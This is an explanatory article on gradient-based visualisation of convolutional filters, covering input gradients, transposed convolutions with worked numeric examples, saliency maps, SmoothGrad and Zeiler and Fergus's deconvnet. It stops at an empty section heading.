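# Gradient-based visualisation of convolutional filters in deeper neural network layers

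## Why a deeper filter's weights cannot simply be displayed

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights over many example images to improve the network's answers. Gradient-based visualisation methods draw a picture of what a single filter responds to. They all use the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how much the filter's response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

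*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first work of this kind on convolutional networks to 2013. A year earlier, AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The filters of its first layer can be displayed as small colour pictures because their weights multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels. This does not work for the other four layers, because their weights multiply the outputs of earlier filters.

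### What a convolutional layer computes

Take a tiny grey image of six rows and six columns, where 0 is black and 1 is white, with a white stripe two pixels wide down the middle. Every row reads 0 0 1 1 0 0. Take also a filter of 3×3 weights in which every row reads −1 0 1. The layer lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the filter one pixel to the right and does the same again, and so on across and down. The filter fits in four positions each way, so the sums fill a 4×4 grid whose rows are all alike:

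```
one row of the image       0   0   1   1   0   0
one row of the filter     -1   0   1
one row of responses       3   3  -3  -3
after ReLU                 3   3   0   0
after 2×2 max pooling      3       0
```

The grid of responses is a feature map, or channel. Each of its sixteen positions is a unit, meaning the filter applied at one place. (Many papers write "kernel" for filter and "neuron" for unit.) Here the response is positive where the image goes from dark to bright and negative where it goes from bright to dark. ReLU, the function max(0, t), sets negative responses to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Max pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The stride is the distance a window moves at each step. In this example it is 1 for the filter and 2 for the pooling. With a stride of 2, the filter would have produced a map of only 2×2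 units.

A real layer has many filters, each of which produces its own feature map. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet's first layer as 96 filters of size 11×11×3, which move over a 224×224 colour image with a stride of 4. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, each of the 96 maps has 55×55 units, for a total of 290,400, and all the units in a map share the same 364 numbers (11×11×3 weights and one bias, a constant added to every sum). One picture of a filter is therefore enough for its whole feature map.

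### Printing the weights

An 11×11×3 first-layer filter has one weight for each red, green and blue value of each pixel in its window, so it has the same shape as a small colour image. We can display it as an image after rescaling the weights to the range of a screen, with zero as mid-grey.

A printed first-layer filter also shows the image patch it responds to most strongly. A unit's response is the sum of weight times pixel, and among all patches of equal overall strength, that sum is largest for the patch proportional to the weights. In AlexNet these patches are mostly edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours, such as blue against orange. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, reports that first layers trained on colour images contain both kinds of patch, whatever the architecture. An 11×11 filter is large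 enough to show a recognisable pattern, but the 3×3 filters in the first layer of a network such as VGG-16 are too small to show much.

AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters of size 5×5×48. Each filter has 48 slices because it takes in 48 feature maps from the layer below, rather than the three colour channels of an image. (The layer below has 96 maps, but Krizhevsky and his co-authors split the network over two graphics cards, and a second-layer filter receives only the maps on its own card.) A screen has only three colour channels, so it cannot show all 48 slices as a single colour image. Filters in the third layer measure 3×3×256, so they have even more slices to display.

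The slices can be printed one by one as grey squares. AlexNet's second layer would produce 12,288 squares of 25 weights each. Shahroudnejad reproduces a smaller case from an online demonstration, a second layer of 20 filters of size 5×5×16, and finds the patterns "not quite understandable". A bright spot in slice 7 means that the unit's response rises when channel 7 is active at that spot, but it does not show what in the image makes channel 7 active. The squares can still help check training. Stanford's course notes, *Cs231n Visualizing Convnets*, describe AlexNet's second-layer weights as harder to interpret than the first layer's but still smooth and free of noise, whereas noisy weights can be a sign that training stopped too early.

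Reducing the number of slices gives prettier pictures. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates many channels as mixtures of a few, to reduce a deep filter's input channels to three and show them as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures have clear spatial structure, and they led to the discovery of horizontal bands in the last convolutional layers of some networks. But the colours stand for mixtures of channels and still have no fixed meaning in the image.

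The same article also labels each input channel with a picture of what that channel responds to. For a car filter in the network InceptionV1, a variant of this idea shows windows in the filter's upper positions and wheels in its lower ones. This is informative, but it requires a way to picture the input channels. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, object that such labels can themselves be hard to interpret.

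Because of the ReLU between layers, a deeper filter cannot be converted to pixel weights by multiplying the layers together. Without the ReLU, two convolutions in a row would amount to a single convolution with a larger filter, which would have three colour slices again. Suppose one first-layer filter has rows −1 0 1, another has rows 1 0 −1, and a second-layer unit adds up their responses at the same place. Multiplied out, the weights cancel, and the combined filter is blank. Yet the unit responds strongly to a vertical edge of either kind, because the ReLU sets the second filter's response to zero at a dark-to-bright edge and the first filter's response to zero at a bright-to-dark edge.

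Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in InceptionV1. Some of its units respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In the multiplied-out weights, channels two layers back that respond to fine texture seem to have no influence on these units, but they raise the response in some images and lower it in others. One of the remedies the article suggests is to compute the gradient for a particular example, since the example determines which ReLUs let their input through.

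### How much of the image reaches a unit

A 5×5 filter in the second layer covers far more than 5×5 pixels, since each value it takes in already summarises a window of the image. The region of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network in which each layer feeds only the next. If layer l has a window of width kₗ and a stride of sₗ, then after L layers

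r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁), summed over l = 1 to L.

Each layer widens the field by its window width minus one, and every earlier stride multiplies that increase, because neighbouring values in a coarser map lie further apart in the image. For the first layer there are no earlier strides and the product is 1. A ReLU acts on single values, so it counts as a layer of width 1 and adds nothing. VGG-16 begins with two 3×3 convolutions, a 2×2 max pooling with stride 2 and a third 3×3 convolution:

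| Layer | Window width | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Third convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

A unit in the third convolution thus depends on a square of 10×10 pixels, although its filter is only three positions wide. AlexNet's receptive field grows faster because its first convolution has a stride of 4. The field is 11 pixels wide after that convolution, 19 after the 3×3 pooling (stride 2) and 51 after the 5×5 filters of the second layer. Araujo and his co-authors computed the fields of whole networks as 195 pixels for a version of AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for the 50-layer ResNet. In the deepest networks, the field is usually larger than the image.

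The pixels in this region do not affect the unit equally. With two successive 3-wide convolutions of stride 1 along a single row, the five pixels in the field reach the unit by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths, so the middle pixel has the most ways to affect it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that only a fraction of the field has significant influence. The formula therefore gives an outer limit, and a unit's response may depend on a much smaller area.

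### Showing the patches that excite a filter

The simplest alternative to displaying a filter's weights is to look at the image patches that activate it most. Selvaraju's lecture slides, *Visualizing CNNs*, describe how to do this. The first step is to choose a layer and a channel, for instance channel 17 of a layer with 128 channels of 13×13 units, then run many images through the network and record the channel's responses. The next is to find the units with the highest values and crop their receptive fields from the images. If the crops all contain dog faces, the filter probably has something to do with dog faces.

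The method needs no calculus, and every picture it yields is a piece of a real photograph. But it can only find what the image collection contains, and it doesn't show which part of each patch activated the filter. A crop 195 pixels wide may contain a muzzle, a collar and some grass. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) criticised earlier displays of crops for this second limitation. They paired each of their own patches (nine per feature map) with a second picture, projected back from the feature map, showing the structure in the patch that activated it.

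Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how wide that gap can be in a whole classifier. Its designers deliberately chose training pictures in which wolves always stood in snow and huskies never did. The classifier was accurate, but it labelled huskies in snow as wolves, and a method that marks influential pixels highlighted the background. The images that scored highest for "wolf" would have been full of wolves, so a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the classifier recognised the animal.

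### Two questions and two gradients

Asking what a filter responds to can mean asking which part of a given image excites the unit, or which of all possible images would excite it most. Grün and colleagues classify methods by this distinction. The methods they call "deconvolutional" work backwards from a response, layer by layer, to each pixel's contribution. Those they call "input reconstruction" methods build an image, and some change its pixels step by step to make the response as high as possible.

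In the first layer, a picture of the filter answers both questions. In deeper layers, the two questions have different answers. For the unit that responds to both kinds of vertical edge, the answer to the first question depends on which edge the photograph contains. The second question has two equally good answers, and a search that stops at one does not reveal the other. Zeiler and Fergus made a related criticism of the earliest such search, by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. They said that it needed a carefully chosen starting image and did not show which changes to the image leave the response intact.

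One can answer the first question without gradients by sliding a grey square over the image and noting how far the response drops at each position. Selvaraju's slides describe this method as faithful but very computationally intensive, since the network must run again for each position. The gradient covers all the pixels in one backward pass, but it measures the effect of very small changes, which may differ from the effect of covering a whole region.

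Readers who know how networks learn will have met a gradient already, and it is a different one. In training, the quantity of interest is the error on a batch of examples (128 images at a time for AlexNet). The gradient gives the derivative of that error with respect to every weight, some 60 million of them in AlexNet's case, and the training program then changes the weights. For visualisation the weights stay fixed. The quantity of interest is the response o of one unit, and the derivative is with respect to the pixels X, taken at a particular image X₀:

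S = ∂o/∂X, evaluated at X = X₀.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give this equation for an output of the network, but it also applies to a unit in any layer. The result S, the input gradient, has one number for each colour of each pixel, 224×224×3 for AlexNet, so it has the shape of an image whatever the unit's depth. For a first-layer unit, before its ReLU, S equals the filter's weights at the unit's place in the image and zero everywhere else. For a deeper unit, backpropagation carries the derivative back through every layer in between, using a transposed convolution at each convolutional layer.

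## Computing the gradient of a filter's response with transposed convolutions

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the input gradient to show which parts of a photograph affect a network's score for an object class. The network was similar to AlexNet but slightly narrower, and the score came from its last layer. The backward pass has the same steps for a unit in any layer, and a five-pixel image is enough to show them.

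### A convolution as a matrix

Take a grey image that is a single row of five pixels, x = (1, 2, 0, 1, 3), and a first-layer filter (1, 0, −1) with a stride of 1. The filter fits in three positions and gives the responses 1 − 0 = 1, 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − 3 = −3. Multiplying x by a matrix C gives the same three numbers:

```
       1   0  -1   0   0
C =    0   1   0  -1   0          C x = (1, 1, -3)
       0   0   1   0  -1
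```

Each row of C stands for one position of the filter, with the filter's weights at the pixels it covers and zeros everywhere else. A two-dimensional image works the same way once its pixels are put in one long list. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, show the matrix for a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image, which has 4 rows and 16 columns. For AlexNet's first layer, the matrix would have about 44 billion entries, with at most 363 weights in any row. Software therefore never builds the matrix and slides the filter instead, but the matrix makes the gradient easy to derive.

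Let y = Cx be the responses, and let g be the gradient of the final response o with respect to y. Then gᵢ is the rate at which o rises as yᵢ rises. A small increase in pixel xⱼ raises each yᵢ by Cᵢⱼ times that increase, and o rises by gᵢ times the change in yᵢ. The pixel has no other route to o, so the sum over all the responses is the whole derivative:

∂o/∂xⱼ = Σ Cᵢⱼ gᵢ, summed over i, or for all the pixels at once, ∂o/∂x = Cᵀg.

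Here Cᵀ is the transpose of C, which is C with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by Cᵀ is the transposed convolution, which is named after this matrix, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The columns of C show why this works. The third column is (−1, 0, 1) because the third pixel has weight −1 in the first response, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.

### Two layers worked through

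We now add a ReLU and a second layer with the filter (2, −1, 1). This filter fits in only one position on the three responses, so the layer has a single unit, which is the chosen unit.

```
forward
  image                              1   2   0   1   3
  after first filter (1, 0, -1)      1   1  -3
  after ReLU                         1   1   0
  after second filter (2, -1, 1)     1

backward
  gradient at the ReLU's output      2  -1   1
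  gradient at the ReLU's input       2  -1   0
  gradient at the pixels             2  -1  -2   1   0
```

The final response is 2×1 − 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. Its derivatives with respect to its three inputs are the second filter's weights, so the backward signal starts as (2, −1, 1).

At the ReLU, the first two responses were positive and went through unchanged. A small change in either of them also goes through unchanged, so the derivative is 1. The third response was −3, and a small change leaves the ReLU's output at 0, so the derivative there is 0. Multiplying the backward signal by this mask of ones and zeros, (1, 1, 0), gives (2, −1, 0). (At exactly 0 the ReLU has no derivative, and software usually takes it to be 0.)

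The last step multiplies (2, −1, 0) by Cᵀ. The first pixel enters only the first response, with weight 1, so it gets 1×2 = 2. The third pixel gets −1×2 + 1×0 = −2. The fifth pixel enters only the third response, which the ReLU blocked, so it gets 0.

Changing the first pixel from 1 to 1.1 confirms the first of these numbers. The first filter's responses become (1.1, 1, −3), and the final response becomes 2×1.1 − 1 = 1.2. The final response has risen by 0.2, twice the change in the pixel.

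### Pooling and deeper networks

In a max pooling layer, a small change to a value affects the output only if that value is the largest in its window, so the whole backward signal goes to the position of the maximum. If a window contains 1, 4 and 2 and the backward signal is 5, the three positions get 0, 5 and 0. The program therefore has to record the position of each maximum, called a switch, during the forward pass. Where windows overlap, as in AlexNet, one value can be the maximum of several windows and gets the sum of their signals.

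Going further back means repeating the same steps. Take a network of n convolutional layers, with a chosen unit in the last of them. Let Cᵢ be the matrix of layer i, and let Dᵢ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every response that the ReLU after that layer let through and a 0 for every response it blocked. Let c be the weights of the chosen unit, laid out over the values it takes in. The input gradient is

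S = C₁ᵀ D₁ C₂ᵀ D₂ … Cₙ₋₁ᵀ Dₙ₋₁ c.

The calculation runs from right to left. If max pooling follows layer i, the formula has an extra factor Pᵢᵀ immediately to the right of Dᵢ. Each row of Pᵢ has a single 1, at the position of the maximum. In the five-pixel example, the formula reduces to C₁ᵀ D₁ c.

The weights in this product are the same for every image, but the masks and switches depend on the image. Biases do not appear, since adding a constant to a sum does not change its derivative. They still affect the gradient indirectly, because a bias can change whether a response is positive and so whether its entry in D is 1 or 0.

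### The transpose as a sliding filter

Software also computes Cᵀg by sliding a filter. With a stride of 1, it pads each end of g with one fewer zero than the filter's width, then slides the reversed filter over the result. For g = (2, −1, 0) and the filter (1, 0, −1), it slides (−1, 0, 1) over (0, 0, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0). The five sums are 2, −1, −2, 1 and 0, as before. The filter has to be reversed because its last weight multiplies the third pixel in the first response, while its first weight multiplies that pixel in the third response. In two dimensions, the filter is flipped both left to right and top to bottom.

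A filter has one slice for each input channel. To get the gradient at one input channel, the program convolves each filter's backward signal with that filter's flipped slice for the channel and adds up the results. A transposed convolution therefore takes one map per filter in the layer and produces one map per input channel. The backward pass ends at the first layer with one map each for red, green and blue.

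A stride larger than 1 requires one more step. Suppose the filter moves two pixels at a time, so it takes only the first and third positions on the five pixels. Dumoulin and Visin point out that this is equivalent to using a stride of 1 and discarding every second response. The final response cannot depend on the discarded one, so its gradient is 0. The program puts that zero back between the two entries, then proceeds as before. For a gradient of (2, −1), it slides −1 0 1 over 0 0 2 0 −1 0 0 and gets (2, 0, −3, 0, 1). In general, a stride of s requires s − 1 zeros between neighbouring entries. The third pixel now lies under two positions of the filter and the others under only one. This unevenness can produce checkerboard patterns in the pictures.

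A stride also makes the size of the original image ambiguous. Six pixels would give the same two responses as five, because the filter does not reach the sixth, so the program needs the original size and must set the sixth pixel's gradient to 0. If the forward pass added a border of zeros around the image, the backward pass removes that border, as the manual for the software *MatConvNet* (2014) describes.

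*Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?* (2016) lists fractional, sub-pixel, inverse, up and backward convolution as other names for transposed convolution, along with "deconvolution". Dumoulin and Visin advise against "deconvolution" because in mathematics it means undoing a convolution, which the transpose does not do. Applying Cᵀ to the first filter's responses (1, 1, −3) gives (1, 1, −4, −1, 3), not the original image (1, 2, 0, 1, 3). The result has the right number of pixels, but the middle three have the wrong values, and the first and last match only because the image's third pixel is 0. No operation could recover the image from these responses, because brightening all five pixels by the same amount leaves every response unchanged.

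Transposed convolutions are also used outside visualisation. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) describes networks that label every pixel of an image. These networks use transposed convolutions, with weights learned in training, to enlarge a coarse map of labels to the size of the image. *Comparison of CNN-based deep learning architectures for unsteady CFD acceleration* (2025) mentions the same use in autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. In a gradient calculation, the transposed convolution uses the forward filter's weights, flipped, so no weights need to be learned.

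### What the gradient measures

As long as no response changes sign at a ReLU and no maximum moves to another position, the masks and switches stay the same and the network is a fixed chain of matrices. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) describes a ReLU network around almost every image as the map x′ → Jx′ + c, which multiplies the pixels by fixed weights J and adds a constant c. For a single unit, J has one row, which is the input gradient.

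Within such a region, a deep unit behaves exactly like a first-layer filter with weights S, plus a constant. This is the best reason for displaying S as an image. But S can change with the input image. For example, the second-layer unit described earlier, which responds to vertical edges of either kind, has a gradient with rows −1 0 1 at a dark-to-bright edge and 1 0 −1 at a bright-to-dark edge.

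Outside the region, the gradient can be badly wrong. In the five-pixel example the third pixel has a gradient of −2, so raising it from 0 to 2 should take the response from 1 down to −3. The response falls only to −1, because the first filter's response turns negative on the way and the ReLU blocks it. The fifth pixel has a gradient of 0, yet lowering it from 3 to −1 doubles the response to 2. (Negative pixel values are normal, since many networks take images from which the average has been subtracted.)

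*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) discusses an even simpler case with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Because of this effect, called saturation, a filter that already responds as strongly as it can to an eye may have no gradient at the eye. The gradient therefore identifies the pixels where the smallest change would have the greatest effect, as Simonyan and colleagues describe it, but does not measure how much each pixel contributed to the response.

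Srinivas and Fleuret prove that in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the products gives the response. In the example, the sum is 2×1 − 1×2 − 2×0 + 1×1 + 0×3 = 1, which matches the response. Multiplying every pixel by a positive number k multiplies every response by k and changes no signs, so f(kx) = k f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives the sum of gradient times pixel on the left and f(x) on the right.

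If we add a bias of 1 to the first filter, its responses become (2, 2, −2). The ReLU still blocks only the third, so the final response is 2×2 − 1×2 = 2. The gradient has not changed, so the sum of gradient times pixel is still 1. The missing 1 comes from the bias, which reaches the final response through two routes with weights 2 and −1. Srinivas and Fleuret's general formula adds such a term for every bias. They also count the stored averages in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales responses, as biases, and found that these are often much larger than the ordinary ones. In many real networks, the sum may therefore be far from the response.

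They also prove that no map with one number per input value can fix this in general. A linear function of D input values has D weights and a constant, but the map holds only D numbers. The map can stay the same throughout a linear region, as the gradient does, or it can let one recover the response, but it cannot always do both.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building networks without biases. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) does this for networks that remove noise from photographs. Each pixel of the cleaned image is then exactly a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, and the gradient gives the weights. Displayed as an image, the weights for a pixel form a filter that adapts to the structure around it. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) extends this interpretation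 to other kinds of network by adding a wrapper that rescales the input and output. When tested on much weaker noise than in training, an unwrapped network blurred the image, and its diffuse filters help to explain why. The wrapped network's filters followed the edges. Networks that classify images usually have biases, so their gradients can't be read as exact weights in this way.

### Getting the gradient from a real network

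The backward pass usually starts from the unit in the feature map with the highest response to the photograph. The signal starts as 1 at that unit and 0 at all the others in its layer. Zazo (2018), in *Visualization of convolutional networks and neural style transfer*, describes this step as setting the other activations to zero.

Starting with a 1 at every unit of the feature map gives the gradient of the channel's summed response. This covers the whole photograph in one picture, but influences in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the sum of the first filter's three responses has the gradient (1, 1, 0, −1, −1). The third pixel's value is 0 because its influences on two of the responses cancel. For a filter that responds to edges, summing over the map can cancel most of the pattern.

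The choice of channel also matters. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) choose channels in ResNet-50 by their contribution to the output. Strength of response alone would be a poor guide to contribution, since they found that a highly active unit may lower the score of the class. They then map the selected channels back to the image to show what drove them.

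The gradient is best computed from the response before the ReLU. This makes no difference when the response is positive, but an inactive unit has a gradient of 0 after the ReLU, so its picture is blank. If the second filter in the example were (−2, 1, −1), its response would be −1 and the ReLU would turn it into 0. The gradient taken before the ReLU is (−2, 1, 2, −1, 0), which shows how to change the image to make the unit respond.

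For a class, the equivalent choice is the raw score, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall, so the gradient of a probability mixes evidence for that class with evidence against the others. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used raw scores when they optimised images to represent a class.

Nobody has to program the transposed convolutions by hand. Libraries such as PyTorch have automatic differentiation, which records each operation of the forward pass, along with the masks and switches, and then applies the matching backward rule to each in reverse order. The whole calculation takes a few lines:

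```
model.eval()                    # turn off the random steps of training
x.requires_grad_(True)          # x is one image, 1×3×224×224
r = layers_before_relu(x)       # responses of the chosen layer
o = r[0, channel, row, col]     # or r[0, channel].sum()
o.backward()                    # one backward pass
S = x.grad[0]                   # the input gradient, 3×224×224
```

`layers_before_relu` is the part of the network that ends at the chosen convolution. Stopping there also avoids the common mistake of reading the convolution's responses after the ReLU has changed them. This can happen when a program runs the whole network before reading the stored responses, because many PyTorch networks let the ReLU overwrite its input to save memory.

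### Turning the gradient into a picture

The gradient has positive and negative numbers, three for every pixel, and a screen needs brightness values between black and white. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the conversion can have a large effect on the impression a viewer gets. The five-pixel example shows some of the differences:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
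|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Signed gradient, as brightness | 100% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Absolute value, as brightness | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The signed version shows zero as mid-grey, as in printed images of first-layer filters. Brightening an input pixel would raise the response where the picture is light and lower it where the picture is dark. This version keeps all the information and shows an edge as a light band beside a dark one. However, most of the picture is grey, and faint patterns are hard to see.

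Taking the absolute value turns the picture into a map of importance, with influential pixels bright on a black background. Pixels 1 and 3 now look the same, although they change the response in opposite directions. Smilkov and colleagues found this version clearer for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign there depends on the context, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have opposite gradients. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign was informative. The sign also matters when the aim is to learn what a filter responds to, because without it a filter for dark-to-bright edges looks the same as one for bright-to-dark edges.

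Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour channels, which gives one grey picture. A pixel with a gradient of 0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue then looks the same as one with 0.5 for all three colours, although the response rises in the first case when the pixel becomes redder and less blue, and in the second when it becomes brighter. The grey picture therefore hides the colour contrast that filters for opposing colours detect. Such filters are common in first layers.

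Gradient times input shows how much each pixel contributes to the response, leaving out the biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the one-step version of integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. The pictures tend to look sharper than those of the gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 also disappears, as pixel 3 does in the table despite having one of the two strongest gradients. If 0 means black, the picture will never highlight a black ball, even when the network correctly recognises it. If the program first subtracts the average image, pixels close to the average disappear instead, so the picture depends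 on how the image was prepared.

Every version needs its values rescaled for display. A few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest, and if the brightest sets the scale, the rest of the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Rescaling each picture separately also hides how strong the gradient was, so a unit that hardly reacts to any change in the image can have as vivid a picture as a very sensitive unit. Pictures of two units can be compared only if they share a scale or their scales are stated.

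### Saliency maps for whole photographs

Simonyan and colleagues made what they called saliency maps for randomly selected ImageNet test photographs. For each photograph, they computed the gradient of the highest class score, took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and averaged the maps from ten crops and mirror images. In the maps they display, the bright pixels tend to fall on the object, although the network was trained only on class labels, without object locations.

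They tested the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program has to draw a box around the object. They used the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours, and the pixels below the 30th percentile of saliency as examples of the background's. A standard segmentation program used these examples to separate object from background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object. With five guesses per image, the error was 46.4%. The winner had an error of 29.9% and their own entry from the year before had 50.0%, and both of those were trained on boxes.

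This is good evidence that the gradient contains information about where an object is. Some of the error must come from misclassification, since the classifier's five guesses left out the right class for 17.7% of the validation images. But the segmentation program also contributed to the result. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and they did not report how well it would do from another starting point, such as the centre of the photograph. A box around an object does not test the fine detail in a map either, which a viewer would use to work out what a filter responds to.

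The detail in such a gradient is mostly grainy. In *Understanding How ConvNets See*, Guerzhoy (2017) shows a typical gradient of a single neuron that is close to zero away from the object but otherwise "not very satisfying". He attributes this to cancellation. A network that detects kittens anywhere in an image has many intermediate units that depend on the same pixel. That pixel may count as evidence for a kitten in one position and against a kitten in another, so its total effect is close to zero.

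Smilkov and colleagues tested how stable the gradient is by moving in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see, tracking the gradient at a single pixel. The gradient changed sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of about 50 copies of the photograph, each with stronger random noise added, usually 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The resulting maps look cleaner, but Smilkov and colleagues judged them only by eye.

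Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded off the corner of the ReLU. On several image datasets, more rounding produced gradients with less fine grain. This suggests that much of the grain is a true property of what the network computes, and that a map smoothed afterwards may look clean but describes a smoother function than the real one. The result does not show whether the grain reflects anything useful the network has learned, which *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats as uncertain.

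### How the gradient relates to the deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, which produced the second picture beside each of their image patches, also runs backwards through the network, but they had not presented it as a gradient. Simonyan and colleagues compared it with the gradient layer by layer, writing Xₙ for the values that enter layer n, f for the chosen unit's response and Rₙ for the deconvnet's backward signal.

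At a convolutional layer the gradient ∂f/∂Xₙ is ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ convolved with the flipped filter, and the deconvnet does the same to Rₙ₊₁. At a max pooling layer both send each value to the recorded position of the maximum. At a ReLU they differ:

gradient: ∂f/∂Xₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ where Xₙ > 0, and 0 elsewhere

deconvnet: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ where Rₙ₊₁ > 0, and 0 elsewhere.

The gradient's mask depends on the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet's depends on the sign of the backward signal. Since this is the only difference, the two methods give identical pictures for a network without ReLUs. With ReLUs, the difference recurs at each layer in the backward pass, so it can grow with depth. This comparison leaves out the contrast normalisation that Zeiler and Fergus's network had between some of its layers.

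The gradient works for more types of layer than the deconvnet does, including fully connected layers such as the one that produces the class scores. Simonyan and colleagues concluded from this that the gradient generalises the deconvnet, but at the ReLU neither method's rule is a special case of the other.

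## The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus

The deconvnet started as a method for learning features from unlabelled images. Zeiler and Fergus later used part of it to look inside a trained classifier. This history explains its name and why they described its pictures as reconstructions, even though the calculation is very close to a gradient.

### Learning features by rebuilding images

In 2010, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described an image model that runs in the opposite direction to a classifier. A classifier starts from pixels and computes feature maps. This model starts from feature maps z and produces an image y by convolving each map with its own filter f and adding up the results:

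y = z₁ ∗ f₁ + z₂ ∗ f₂ + … + z_K ∗ f_K.

Given an image and a set of filters, the program finds maps that reproduce the image, which is a deconvolution in the mathematical sense. The maps together hold more numbers than the image, so many sets of maps would reproduce it. The program chooses among them by minimising the squared error of the rebuilt image plus the sum of the absolute values in the maps, which pushes most of those values to zero. Training alternates between finding the maps for each image and adjusting the filters, which all the images share. A second layer then takes the first layer's maps as its input, and so on.

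Zeiler and his co-authors trained one such model on pictures of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes. The first layers learned edges, the second layers corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third layers patterns such as boxes and parallel lines. Displaying a deeper filter was easy because the path from the maps down to the pixels had no ReLUs or pooling. Each filter therefore had one fixed picture, unlike a filter in the deeper layers of a classifier.

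Fixed pictures are also a limitation, since a T-junction with its stem slightly to the left would need its own filter. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, addressed this by adding max pooling between the layers, with switches that record the position of each maximum. On the way down to the pixels, an unpooling step returns each value to its recorded position, as the gradient's backward pass does. The same filter can then produce many versions of a shape, depending on the image's switches. To display a filter, they found its strongest response in the training images and projected it down using that image's switches. For some filters they showed the 25 strongest responses the same way.

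They also tested reconstruction without the recorded positions. Spreading each value evenly over its window blurred the rebuilt images, and always putting it in the centre made the lines jitter. In this model, pooling also took the maximum across neighbouring feature maps, so each switch recorded which map the maximum came from as well as its position. Discarding the record of the map severely deformed the objects.

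### From unlabelled images to a trained classifier

In *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) gives several reasons for leaving this line of work. It was hard to beat the best classifiers using features learned without labels. Adding a classification goal made training unstable, and the repeated search for feature maps was too slow and needed too much memory for millions of images. AlexNet's success in 2012 was a further reason to switch to ordinary convolutional networks.

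The downward path still worked with the new networks because it consists of filtering and unpooling, and a trained classifier has the filters and switches these steps need. Zeiler and Fergus first used it as a probe in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), which introduced a pooling method that picks a value from each window at random, favouring stronger responses. Later that year they applied it to a network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. The deconvnet kept the name from its original purpose, but in this role it learns nothing and does not solve a deconvolution problem.

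### The steps of the backward pass

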